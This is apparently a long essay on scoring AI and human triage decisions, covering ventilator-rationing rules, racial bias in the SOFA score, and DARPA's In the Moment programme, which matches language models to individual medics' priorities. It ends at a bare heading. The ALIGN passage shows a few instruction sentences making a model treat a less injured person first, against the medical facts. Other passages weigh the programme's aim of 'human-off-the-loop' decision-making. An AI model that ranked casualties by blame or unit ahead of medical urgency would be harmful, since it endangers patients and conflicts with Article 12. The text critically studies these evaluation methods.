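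*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied New York's rule to 674 patients from one hospital system. The rule ranks patients by SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), a score for how badly six organ systems are failing. Over 15 days, it would have withheld or withdrawn ventilators from about 164 people, 44.4% of whom actually survived. Of the new patients who would have received the withdrawn ventilators, 34.8% survived. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.06), but it suggests that a rule meant to save the most lives might have moved ventilators to people less likely to live. Testing how accurately staff applied the rule would not have detected this problem.

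Walsh's group assumed that every patient refused a ventilator dies, and this assumption is the weak point. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger platform for comparing eight allocation rules, and also tests what happens if 10% or 30% of the refused patients who survived in reality would have lived without a ventilator. This check is useful, but it changes every rule's extra deaths by about the same proportion, so it is unlikely to change which rule comes first. The order could change if fitter patients are more likely to survive without a ventilator, because a lottery refuses more of them than a severity score does. Mass-casualty triage is even harder to simulate, because few records show how a bleeding casualty would have done after waiting another hour.

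Even a perfect simulation cannot settle which outcome matters. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) tested several rules for allocating ventilators on 3,707 ventilator admissions in Rochester, New York, assuming one ventilator for every two patients. Compared with a lottery, giving priority to younger age bands saved about 29 more lives per 1,000 patients, New York's rule saved 13 more, and Maryland's saved 8.5 more. Age bands also saved about 3,400 extra years of life per 1,000 patients, while the New York and Maryland rules each saved roughly 420, so the conflict that many ethicists expected between saving lives and saving years did not appear.

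Every rule except the lottery and New York's saved significantly fewer lives among White patients than among Black and Hispanic patients. Someone who wants to save the most lives would choose age bands, while someone who insists on equal benefit across racial groups would choose New York's rule.

### Agreement with an expert panel

Researchers can instead ask a panel of experts to tag the same cases, then score each decision by how closely it matches the experts' tags. This method doesn't require patient outcomes, but the experts must mostly agree, because their disagreements limit how high the score can be.

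Suppose ten experts tag 100 cases, agree unanimously on 40, and split six to four on the other 60. On a split case, a program can match at most six of the ten experts, so its average agreement with them can't exceed 40 + (0.6 × 60) = 76%. Two experts picked at random agree with each other in 68% of cases. A program that always gives the majority answer will therefore agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it hasn't judged any case better than they did. Scoring against the majority vote would raise the maximum to 100%, but only by marking four of the ten experts wrong on every split case.

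Studies of triage usually report agreement as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both correct for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* tested an ambulance-crew version of the South African Triage Scale on 30 written cases. Alpha was 0.60, which the study rates as poor. The raters all agreed on only three cases, and on nine their ratings spanned all four triage levels. In *Reliability and validity of Chengdu pediatric emergency triage criteria*, two nurses triaged 20 simulated cases at a Chinese children's emergency department. Kappa was 0.60 between the nurses and 0.73 between the nurses and a team of experts. These figures are for everyday emergencies, and agreement could well be lower in the noise and hurry of a disaster.

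A split vote alone doesn't show why panel members disagree. The ambulance raters could raise a patient's level on their own judgment, but when the researchers left those changes out, alpha rose only to 0.62. Most of the disagreement therefore came from applying the written scale, and some of it may have been mistakes. Researchers can check by giving the experts the same cases again a few weeks later and asking for their reasons. If an expert contradicts her earlier answer, the change is probably noise. If two experts each repeat their answers and defend them on different grounds, the disagreement is real, and averaging their votes will not resolve it.

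### A weighted sum of values

Another approach is to measure each value separately and add up the results. Suppose a service is comparing two plans for loading ambulances. Plan A saves 80% of casualties and reaches 50% of the worst injured in time. Plan B saves 70% and reaches 75%. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight on survival:

score = w × (% saved) + (1 − w) × (% of worst injured reached in time)

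| | Saved | Worst injured reached | Score if w = 0.6 | Score if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80% | 50% | 68 | 74 |
| Plan B | 70% | 75% | 72 | 71 |

Plan A scores higher when 80w + 50(1 − w) > 70w + 75(1 − w), which simplifies to 35w > 25, or w above about 0.71. The choice of w is a value judgment, so more data about the plans would not settle which one is better.

The testers must therefore state w before the test. Weights of 0.70 and 0.75 seem equally reasonable, but B wins at 0.70 and A wins at 0.75, so anyone who sets the weight after seeing the results can pick the winner. The same is true of any composite score, including the one in the DARPA Triage Challenge. However, people don't have to agree on an exact weight if everyone the service consults would put w between 0.4 and 0.6, because B wins throughout that range.

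A weighted sum also depends on how each measure is scaled. Suppose the service decides that any sensible plan reaches half of the worst injured, and rescales that measure so that 50% counts as 0 and 100% still counts as 100. Plan A now scores 0 on it and Plan B scores 50, so A needs a weight above 0.83 to win, even though neither plan has changed.

The sum also lets a large enough gain on one value offset almost any loss on another. With w at 0.8, a plan that saved 90% of casualties but reached only 15% of the worst injured would score 75 and beat both A and B. People who find that unacceptable need to set a minimum for each value before adding.

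### Dominance

Dominance compares plans without weighting the values. One plan dominates another if it is no worse on every value and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other. A third plan, C, that saved 80% of casualties and reached 60% of the worst injured would dominate A, so nobody who cares about both values would have a reason to prefer A. C would not dominate B, because B reaches more of the worst injured.

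Testing whether one plan dominates another requires only a list of values and a measurement of each, but it often doesn't settle which plan is better. If two plans are equally likely to come out ahead on each value, and the values are unrelated, one plan will dominate the other half the time with two values but only about 6% of the time with five. Adding a value can also undo a result. In Herington's simulation, age bands dominate New York's rule on lives and years of life, but not when equal benefit across racial groups is added.

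Chance can also keep a plan from dominating under a strict reading, because a plan that is just as good as another on survival will still come out slightly behind in about half of all tests. Testers can allow a margin, such as one percentage point, but they are then deciding how many deaths are too few to matter. Dominance is most useful as a first filter, to remove plans that are worse under any weighting.

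### An acceptable set

The fifth method counts a choice as an error only if no qualified expert would defend it. With two casualties and one ambulance, sending either casualty would pass, while sending the ambulance away empty would fail. The method needs a panel of experts and a rule for who is qualified. The experts must list every choice they could defend, instead of the usual practice of giving only the one they would make.

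If a choice counts as acceptable whenever at least one expert defends it, a larger panel makes the test easier, because each extra expert can add acceptable choices but never remove one. Even one eccentric expert can make almost any choice acceptable. In the South African scale study, if every level that some rater chose had counted as acceptable, no answer could have been wrong on nine of the 30 cases, and a program that picked levels at random would have passed about 73% of the time. Requiring at least two experts to defend a choice, with written reasons, would make the test stricter.

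A program can also make a defensible choice in every case and still be unfair overall, for example if it faces fifty ties between a man and a woman and chooses the man every time. Scoring therefore needs to check both that each choice is in the acceptable set and how the choices are distributed across groups of patients. The history of ventilator rationing shows why the second check is needed.

### Rationing ventilators by SOFA score

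In early 2020, American states and hospitals were preparing for a shortage of ventilators, and most of their rules ranked patients by SOFA score. SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, and a higher total means a sicker patient. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* that its designers meant it to monitor intensive-care patients with sepsis, not to predict who would survive.

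SOFA predicted survival badly. Hermsen and colleagues studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 hospitals in the Midwest. They measured prediction by the AUC, the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who lived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and SOFA's was 0.54 in the hospitals they set aside for testing.

The cut-offs also differed, so a patient with a score of 7 had top priority under the New York and Maryland systems but second priority under Pennsylvania's. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same patients and found that one put 4.3% of them in the lowest group and the other put 8.9% there, and that the two groups were largely different people.

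The errors also differed by race. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined about 112,000 intensive-care stays from 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had similar SOFA scores overall, but at the same score Black patients were less likely to die. Part of the reason may be that SOFA assesses kidney function by creatinine in the blood, which tends to be higher in Black patients with equally healthy kidneys. To even out the death rates, the cut-offs for Black patients would have had to be two points higher. By that measure, the strictest system in a severe shortage would have wrongly excluded Black patients from the top group in 15.6% of their stays.

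Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, found a different problem. Six Boston-area hospitals scored their patients in spring 2020 in case they had to ration care, though they never did. The scores combined SOFA with an assessment of longer-term survival. They placed 15.2% of Black patients (12 of 79) in the lowest-priority group, against 8.1% of all other patients (34 of 419), though these counts are small. This score predicted death about equally well for Black and White patients, and Black patients had lower priority because more of them were severely ill.

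These two problems need different remedies. A better predictor would help when a score overestimates a group's risk of death. But if a group scores worse because its members are in fact sicker, after years of worse housing, work and medical care, even a perfect predictor would leave the gap in place. Whether to correct for that gap is a question of values. In Riviello's simulation, replacing the score with a lottery did not solve the problem. When ventilators went only to the top and middle priority groups, the score led to 8 extra deaths among 244 patients and the lottery to 23, with no consistent benefit to any racial group.

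Not every study finds the racial error. In the Rochester data, Herington and colleagues saw no significant racial difference in survival after adjusting for age, and White patients had the higher SOFA scores. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of SOFA that replaced the original in October 2025. At one Boston hospital, the new score separated survivors from non-survivors about equally well in every recorded racial group. But the hospital had no recorded race for 14% of patients, who died at nearly twice the average rate. The score also did much worse for patients aged 75 and over (AUC 0.72) than for those under 45 (0.85). The size of the racial error probably depends on the hospital and the illness, which is a reason to check a score where it will be used.

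States and hospitals revised their rules several times. Massachusetts published its guidelines on 7 April 2020. Advocates objected that scoring patients by existing illnesses would count against minorities and disabled people, and on 20 April the state changed the guidelines so that doctors would estimate life expectancy instead. Colorado modified the SOFA score in 2021 to reduce the effect of creatinine.

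The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, went further. It moved away from SOFA to predictors with better evidence across racial groups, and it corrected for disadvantage directly. The result is a weighted sum in which the lowest total goes first:

- 1 to 4 points for the risk of dying in hospital
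- 4 more points if the patient would probably die within a year anyway
- 1 point off for front-line essential workers
- 1 point off for people from the most deprived neighbourhoods

A bus driver who has a 60% risk of dying and lives in a very deprived neighbourhood gets 3 points for risk and loses one each for his job and his neighbourhood, for a total of 1. An accountant who has a 20% risk and lives in a prosperous suburb also gets 1, so they tie. The younger patient then goes first if their ages differ significantly, and otherwise the choice is random. The policy gives reasons for including each item, but the size of each adjustment is a further choice. If each item took off half a point instead of one, the bus driver would score 2, and the accountant would go first because his score is lower.

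Hermsen and colleagues report that many states removed age from their rules after guidance from federal civil-rights officials. A model based on SOFA alone predicted that 14% of patients over 80 and 13% of those under 40 would die. The actual rates were 31% and 5%. Adding age raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.62 and reduced the racial errors in most groups but did not eliminate them. A state that leaves age out to protect older people therefore accepts more deaths overall, and perhaps more racial error.

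### Accountability for reasonableness

None of the five methods can say how many points a deprived neighbourhood should be worth, or what w should be. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a way to handle such questions in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), an article about how insurers decide which treatments to cover. They argued that people who disagree about what is fair may still agree on a fair way to decide. Their test, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

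1. **Publicity.** The decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone it affects.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
3. **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and those in charge can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

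For Plans A and B, the service would publish its weight and its reasons before the test, hear objections, and then keep the weight fixed until the results were in. This must all happen before a disaster, because the service could not hold a consultation during one.

The ventilator rules met these conditions unevenly. New York's guideline gives a public reason for settling ties by lottery. As *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* explains, first come, first served penalises poorer people who may reach hospital later. Under the Pittsburgh policy, a patient refused a ventilator can appeal a mistake by the triage team in the score or the tiebreaker, but can't appeal the framework itself. That is sensible when the decision can't wait, but the framework then needs another route for challenges. The policy provides for an outside team to review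 the pattern of decisions for unintended disparities.

The main criticism is that the relevance condition excludes too little. Fair-minded people accept both saving the most lives and helping the worst injured as relevant reasons, so weights of 0.6 and 0.8 both pass, although they lead to different plans. To make the condition stricter, somebody has to decide who counts as fair-minded, and that decision may reflect their own values. Annette Rid, in *Justice and Procedure* (2009), asked how following the steps is supposed to make a decision fair as well as legitimate.

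Daniels's reply, developed in *Just Health* (2008), is that general principles of justice do not settle cases like these. People have no agreed principle for how far to favour the worst off over the best overall result, so nobody can give a critic the right weight. The choice is instead left to a fair procedure, which still excludes considerations such as a patient's wealth or friends on the committee. Published reasons also build up into something like case law, so a service that chose a weight of 0.6 last year has to explain why it wants 0.8 now.

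The reply works well for a choice between defensible weights, but less well for harms that nobody involved has noticed. A committee could have met all four conditions in 2019 and still adopted SOFA without knowing that the score overestimated Black patients' risk of death. Finding that out required comparing the predictions with patients' actual outcomes, group by group.

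## Matching a machine to a decision-maker's priorities

DARPA's In the Moment programme starts from an individual's priorities, whereas a published procedure gives a whole service one set. Its researchers measure how a particular medic sets priorities, build a machine that sets them the same way, and ask whether the medic would hand decisions over to it. The premise is that people delegate more readily to a machine that sets priorities as they do, especially where experts disagree and nobody can judge the machine by its accuracy.

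### The programme and its change of course

DARPA took the idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the edge of an organ or tumour, so researchers check whether a machine's line falls within the spread of the experts' lines. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which announced the programme, proposed doing the same with decisions. Researchers would give trusted people hard scenarios, record the spread of their answers, and see where the machine's answers fell.

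The work has four parts, which DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) assigns to these teams:

- Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology (SoarTech) measure people's attributes, meaning their tendencies in setting priorities.
- Kitware and Parallax build algorithms that match those attributes.
- CACI runs the evaluation.
- A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses advise on ethics, law and policy.

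The programme defines "trust" narrowly, as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*). Matt Turek, who managed the programme, expected its results to support both fully automated systems and ones that a person could override. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, quote a more ambitious aim of the programme's, to develop algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities". This would mean delegating decisions to algorithms, which goes well beyond decision support.

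DARPA planned to spend two years on triage in small military units, then 18 months on mass-casualty events. The second phase began in April 2025, but by then the plan had changed. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a move into cyber security, where defenders have to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. A hospital's security officer who finds an intruder might shut down the server that holds patient records to protect them, or leave it running so that doctors can read them. Competent officers could disagree about which to do, much as medics disagree about whom to treat first.

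DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for companies bidding for related research, still calls battlefield triage a key use case. It describes cyber defence as a recent addition, meant to show whether the approach works more generally.

### Measuring a medic's attributes

DARPA defines a key attribute as something that shapes an expert's hard decisions apart from competence and expertise. It could be a value, the amount of information someone wants before acting, or a way of handling uncertainty. There is no agreed list, and the teams have tried many. The main evaluation with military medics, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, summarise in a set of slides, used four:

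- **Merit focus:** how far someone sets priorities by patients' moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone sets priorities by patients' ties to their own military unit.
- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

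Researchers measure these attributes with scenario questions rather than by asking medics to rate themselves. Each question forces a choice that brings out one attribute. For example, a medic might have to choose between treating a badly hurt gunman and a less badly hurt bystander he shot. One answer proves little, because the medic may have had some other reason for it, so the researchers look for a pattern over many questions.

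Getting enough answers to profile a person is a practical problem. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. SoarTech's team used about 12 per attribute in one study, which proved too few, and six per scenario in the next. To make up for the missing answers, they smoothed each person's few scores into a continuous curve. Later they inferred each person's attributes by comparing their answers with those of a larger group who had answered both simple trade-off questions and realistic ones.

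### Choosing the nearest option

The machine now has a target, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one for each attribute. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe how Kitware's method uses it:

1. A language model reads the scenario, the definition of one attribute, and five similar scenarios that already have scores.
2. It writes a short reason, then rates every option on that attribute at the same time, so that it can compare them. It repeats this for each attribute.
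3. A separate formula measures how far each option's ratings are from the target, and picks the closest option.

The formula is the ordinary straight-line distance. If an option's ratings are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the target's values are t₁, t₂ and so on, then:

distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

Suppose a soldier has driven his truck into a civilian's car, both drivers are hurt, and a medic from the soldier's unit arrives. Medic A gives a lot of weight to blame and little to her unit, so her target is 0.9 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation. Medic B's target is 0.2 for merit and 0.8 for affiliation.

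| Option | Merit | Affiliation | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the soldier first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| Treat the civilian first | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

A machine matched to medic A treats the civilian first, and one matched to medic B treats the soldier first. The calculation does not include the drivers' injuries. Their severity would affect the choice only if somebody included it as an attribute or removed medically unacceptable options beforehand.

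The formula has two other limits. It weights every attribute equally, although Adams and colleagues suggest adding weights in future work. It also handles moderate views badly. A medic who thinks blame should count a little, perhaps only when the injuries are similar, might have a merit target of 0.5. If one option rates 0 on merit and the other rates 1, both are equally far from her target, and the formula can't choose between them. Kitware's researchers left such ties out when they calculated accuracy.

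The ratings are kept separate from the choice because language models have biases of their own. When Kitware's team described the target in words and let the model choose directly, the model had trouble following targets that set every attribute low. The distance formula did about equally well on high and low targets, and it lets a service reuse the same ratings for a new medic without running the model again.

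It was still far from accurate. The tests used moral questions from an internet forum and ratings of chatbot answers, not triage. With the larger of two models from Meta's open Llama family, it picked the option nearest the target 59% of the time on the moral questions and 68% on the chatbot answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

Parallax used a different, case-based method, which Molineaux, Weber and colleagues describe in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*. The machine looks up earlier decisions in similar situations and adapts them. Cohn and colleagues explain that it searches by the decision-maker's attributes as well as by the patient's condition.

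### The injured thief

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what matching can change. A car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop him. A language model with ordinary instructions treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. When the researchers tell the same model to put a high value on "moral desert" (an earlier name for much the same thing as merit focus), it treats the other person first, on the grounds that they have more moral merit.

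The high and low versions differ only in their instructions. The high version tells the model to favour patients who were hurt while helping others or who were not to blame, and allows it to withhold resources from people injured through wrongdoing or their own neglect. The low version tells it to go by medical urgency or other factors unrelated to conduct. ALIGN uses written instructions like these instead of the distance formula, which makes it simpler but leaves no separate set of ratings to inspect.

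The example shows that a few sentences can reverse a triage decision, even against the medical facts. Ravichandran's team present the example as a demonstration of their software and acknowledge that they have not linked their results to any clinical benefit.

### Scoring the match

The simplest alignment score is a percentage. Hu and colleagues, whose 62 triage scenarios ALIGN also uses, give the machine 1 point when its choice has the level of the attribute that the target calls for, and 0 otherwise. For one attribute:

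alignment accuracy = matching choices ÷ all choices

The overall figure is an average that weights the six attributes equally. Because the dataset has 21 scenarios for saving the most people and only three for following protocol, one protocol scenario counts as much as seven about saving the most people. The scenario writers decided which level each option represents, and at least one other researcher checked the labels.

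In the ALIGN tests, models without a target scored about 50%. That score is nearly guaranteed, because the researchers scored each scenario once against a high target and once against a low one, and a model that ignores the target will usually match one of the two. Four general-purpose language models scored between 66% and 75% when their instructions included a target. A model trained on human values scored 83% overall and 100% on following protocol, though the protocol score is based on three scenarios.

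An average over high and low targets can hide a lopsided result. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) revised the dataset and expanded it to 200 cases. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it matched 87% of the high targets but only 47% of the low ones. Having the model list the relevant factors and score each option raised the match on low targets to 68%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be less lopsided, but a service would need to check.

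SoarTech's score compares whole patterns of choices. A medic who usually favours saving more lives won't do so every time, and a single number for her tendency loses that variation. In a small early test, Cohn and colleagues found that single-number targets squeezed most alignment scores into the range from 0.3 to 0.5, even for machines designed to match perfectly. They switched to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are:

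JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P is the person's distribution of choices, Q is the machine's, and M is the average of the two. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. With base-2 logarithms, the JSD is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose a medic picks the casualty from her own unit in 60 of 100 close calls. A machine that also did so in 60 would have a JSD of 0, and one that did so in all 100 would have a JSD of about 0.24. But a machine could match her totals and still choose her unit in different cases than she would. Neither measure accounts for how the casualties fared.

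### Whether a closer match raises trust

The first results were poor. SoarTech's team asked 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and civilian paramedics to judge decisions by unnamed decision-makers, all of which were machines. The study looked at two attributes, the weight given to the number of lives saved and the weight given to survivors' quality of life. Alignment between participant and machine did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

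The team then redesigned the test, with fewer questions, a standard score for how badly each casualty was hurt, and a list of the options the machine had turned down. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for the number of lives, but not clearly for quality of life. When the researchers rescored the same data with their new way of inferring attributes, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both. The new method may well be better, but the researchers developed it after the old one had given disappointing results, so the quality-of-life result needs to be tested on new participants.

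Smith's group, which overlaps with SoarTech's, ran a pilot with 263 civilians, deliberately choosing people with no medical training to study trust without expertise. The odds of giving a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as large when the machine's choice matched the participant's own, which would raise an even chance of a high rating to about 65%. Explanations mattered most when the machine already agreed with the participant, and Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations reinforce trust instead of creating it. Trust among people who can't tell good triage from bad is an odd basis for delegating decisions to a machine.

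The strongest evidence comes from McVay's slides. CACI's team recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii, and analysed data from 64. Each person answered the scenario questions. The researchers then showed that person decisions by three machines: one chosen because its target was close to the person's attributes, one chosen because its target was far from them, and a baseline machine with no target.

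Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of 0.22 when the machines were matched on one attribute and 0.23 when they were matched on several. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Alignment and trust share about 5% of their variation (the square of the correlation). If both measures roughly follow bell curves, about 57% of the better-matched machines would get an above-average trust rating, compared with 43% of the others. The researchers also picked the most and least similar machines available, which tends to make a correlation larger.

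When the medics had to choose between the aligned machine and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with alignment explaining 5% of the variation in trust ratings, because a forced choice records even a slight preference, while ratings also depend on how generously each person rates and on much else about the decisions. The 85% also does not show that medics would give either machine the job, because they could not refuse both.

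85% is also a target for the programme's second phase, which Kitware has described in two ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes raising the preference for aligned machines over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. These goals are very different, because a medic could prefer the aligned machine in 85 comparisons out of 100 and still make every decision herself. McVay's result resembles the first target but is no evidence that anyone has met the second.

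Published papers are starting to appear. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a four-page conference paper from May. A journal article followed in October, and its title, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), is the programme's central claim.

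A study from outside the programme casts some doubt on whether shared values lead people to delegate. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 adults in Britain and the United States eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. Three chatbots responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second matched the participant's values only in its recommendation, and the third only in its reasons.

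When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the chatbot that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option (40% of choices). Refusals of all three chatbots rose as the chatbot's role grew, from 12% when it would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them, even though one chatbot always agreed with both their reasons and their choice. The tasks were hypothetical and very different from triage, where there may be nobody else to take over. But unlike McVay's forced choice, the study let participants refuse.

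### Virtual reality and the British trial

People may answer written questions one way and act another way with casualties around them. McVay and colleagues checked for this in virtual reality, where participants could move around a scene and triage patients more freely. Participants' scores on the written questions predicted the order in which they treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged people, where they positioned themselves, and how they reacted to a threat. The slides don't give the size of these effects. Large effects would be good evidence that the questions measure something real about how a person does triage, but effects of any size wouldn't show that a machine should do it the same way.

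Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) borrowed the programme's methods and equipment for a trial in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists the factors tested: merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life. Military medics worked through scenarios on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. The medics then reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

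Hiding the AI helps isolate the effect of shared priorities. If the participants had known about it, some would have refused to delegate on principle and others might have been too impressed. However, this means the trial measured willingness to delegate to what participants could take for a fellow medic. The earlier research that Smith and colleagues review is mixed on whether people treat a machine differently from a person. Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people prefer humans to make life-and-death decisions, while Candrian and Scherer found in 2022 that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person. Dstl described the trial in March 2026 without reporting results.

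### What willingness to delegate leaves out

Even a perfect correlation between alignment and trust would not show that matched machines lead to better care. In the example of the two drivers, medic A trusts the machine that treats the civilian first, and medic B trusts the one that treats the soldier first. Both machines have excellent alignment scores, and which driver waits depends on which medic is on duty. If the civilian is bleeding to death, medic B's machine makes a terrible decision, but its alignment score and medic B's trust in it could be just as high.

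Simulated outcomes and sets of acceptable answers can both be used to score care without a single correct answer, so the programme's defenders would be only partly right to reply that nobody can score care where experts disagree. DARPA's original comparison with the spread of experts' answers would have detected a machine that no expert would follow, but a comparison with one person doesn't if that person is the outlier.

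Turek describes the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust, but appropriate trust also depends on competence, which DARPA deliberately excludes from its definition of an attribute. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person should weigh three things before delegating: how closely the agent's values match their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions it can take. Delegating every kind of problem would require a nearly perfect match in values and complete confidence in the agent's beliefs, which people rarely have.

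A machine's accuracy can easily matter more than how closely its priorities match the decision-maker's. Suppose one machine has the same priorities as a medic but misreads 20 casualties in 100, while another misreads only five but has different priorities from hers in a tenth of all cases. If every misreading leads to a choice she would reject, she would reject 20 of the first machine's decisions and about 15 of the second's (the five misread cases and a tenth of the other 95). The second machine therefore serves her priorities better, although a test that compared only priorities would rank it lower.

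Matching can also copy a bias. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of a medic who puts so much weight on quality of life that patients with severe disabilities go to the back of the queue. One medic with that tendency affects the patients in front of her. A machine with her profile could apply it at every site where the service installs it, and she might well approve of its decisions, because people seldom object to their own habits. (Agreement can make people check less carefully too, which is a risk whenever the machine is wrong.)

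The nearest-option rule can exaggerate a decision-maker's bias. Suppose the medic who picks her own unit in 60 of 100 close calls has an affiliation score of 0.6 as a result. If a casualty from her unit rates 1 and a stranger rates 0, the casualty from her unit is always closer to 0.6, so the machine would choose her unit in all 100 cases. SoarTech's comparison of whole patterns would reveal the exaggeration. A machine that chose at random in the right proportions would avoid it, but would still favour her unit 60 times in 100.

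### Treatment order under the First Geneva Convention

Some of these tendencies also conflict with the law of war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention (1949) protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, including enemy soldiers in a medic's care. It allows medics to treat one patient before another only for urgent medical reasons, and it forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinion or similar grounds.

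Merit focus is hard to reconcile with this rule. If an enemy fighter has wounded a soldier and is himself closer to death, Article 12 puts the fighter first, however much he is to blame. The thief was injured in a street, where the Convention doesn't apply, but the ALIGN instructions for a high value on moral desert are written for "a military medical context". A machine that followed them on a battlefield would break the rule whenever it put blame ahead of urgency.

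Affiliation focus has the same problem when the other casualty is in greater need. Dstl's version is milder because it concerns whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable. Urgency can't determine who is treated first in that case, but nothing in the article supports using a patient's unit to decide, and where unit corresponds to nationality, doing so comes close to a distinction the article expressly forbids. Treating the nearest patient first, or choosing at random, would be much easier to defend.

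The First Additional Protocol of 1977 gives civilians similar protection by prohibiting any distinction among the wounded on non-medical grounds. Britain has ratified it, but the United States has only signed it.

The other two attributes in McVay's evaluation do not raise this difficulty in themselves. A medic who takes cover under fire is not ranking patients by who they are, and a medic who leaves a stable patient to look for others may have an urgent medical reason. Mission success, which SoarTech tried in its first study, is more troublesome. A commander may want a lightly wounded radio operator treated first because the unit needs him, which is a military reason rather than a medical one.

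### The case for measuring such attributes

Researchers can still ask about merit or affiliation. DARPA argues that no single set of values will suit every operation. Turek said in DARPA's announcement that a commander's intent changes from one scenario to the next, so risk values fixed in advance would not work for the military. A commander's intent can properly change how much danger medics should accept or how long they should search, but it can't change Article 12, so this argument covers some attributes much better than others.

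A better argument is that these tendencies exist whether or not anyone measures them. If some medics put their own unit first, this already affects their patients, and a service that knows about it can change its training. If McVay's virtual-reality results hold up, written questions could reveal the problem before a real emergency. The service would then be measuring affiliation focus to enforce the Geneva rule.

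A language model given no target also has priorities, which its makers may never have examined. Adams and colleagues found that models with no target tended to pick options that rated high on the attributes being tested. A service that bought such a model would adopt its priorities without seeing them, whereas a written target is a number that a commander, a lawyer or a patient's family could ask about and object to.

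These arguments justify measuring an attribute but give little reason to copy it. SoarTech's researchers partly agree, since they want personal profiles to supplement medical doctrine without overriding it. One way to do that with Kitware's formula would be to remove every option that treats a less urgent patient first, and then choose the remaining option nearest the medic's target. Another would be to set the merit and affiliation targets to 0 for everyone and match only on attributes that the law leaves open. The second method depends on the machine following low targets, and GPT-4o did worst on those.

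McVay's team also suggest matching the machine to the patient instead of the medic. As decision support for a patient's advocate, it could bring the patient's own lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions. This is appealing when a patient's wishes affect only their own care. In a mass-casualty incident it would not settle who goes first, because most of the people waiting would presumably want to go first.

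## What people do when the machine is wrong

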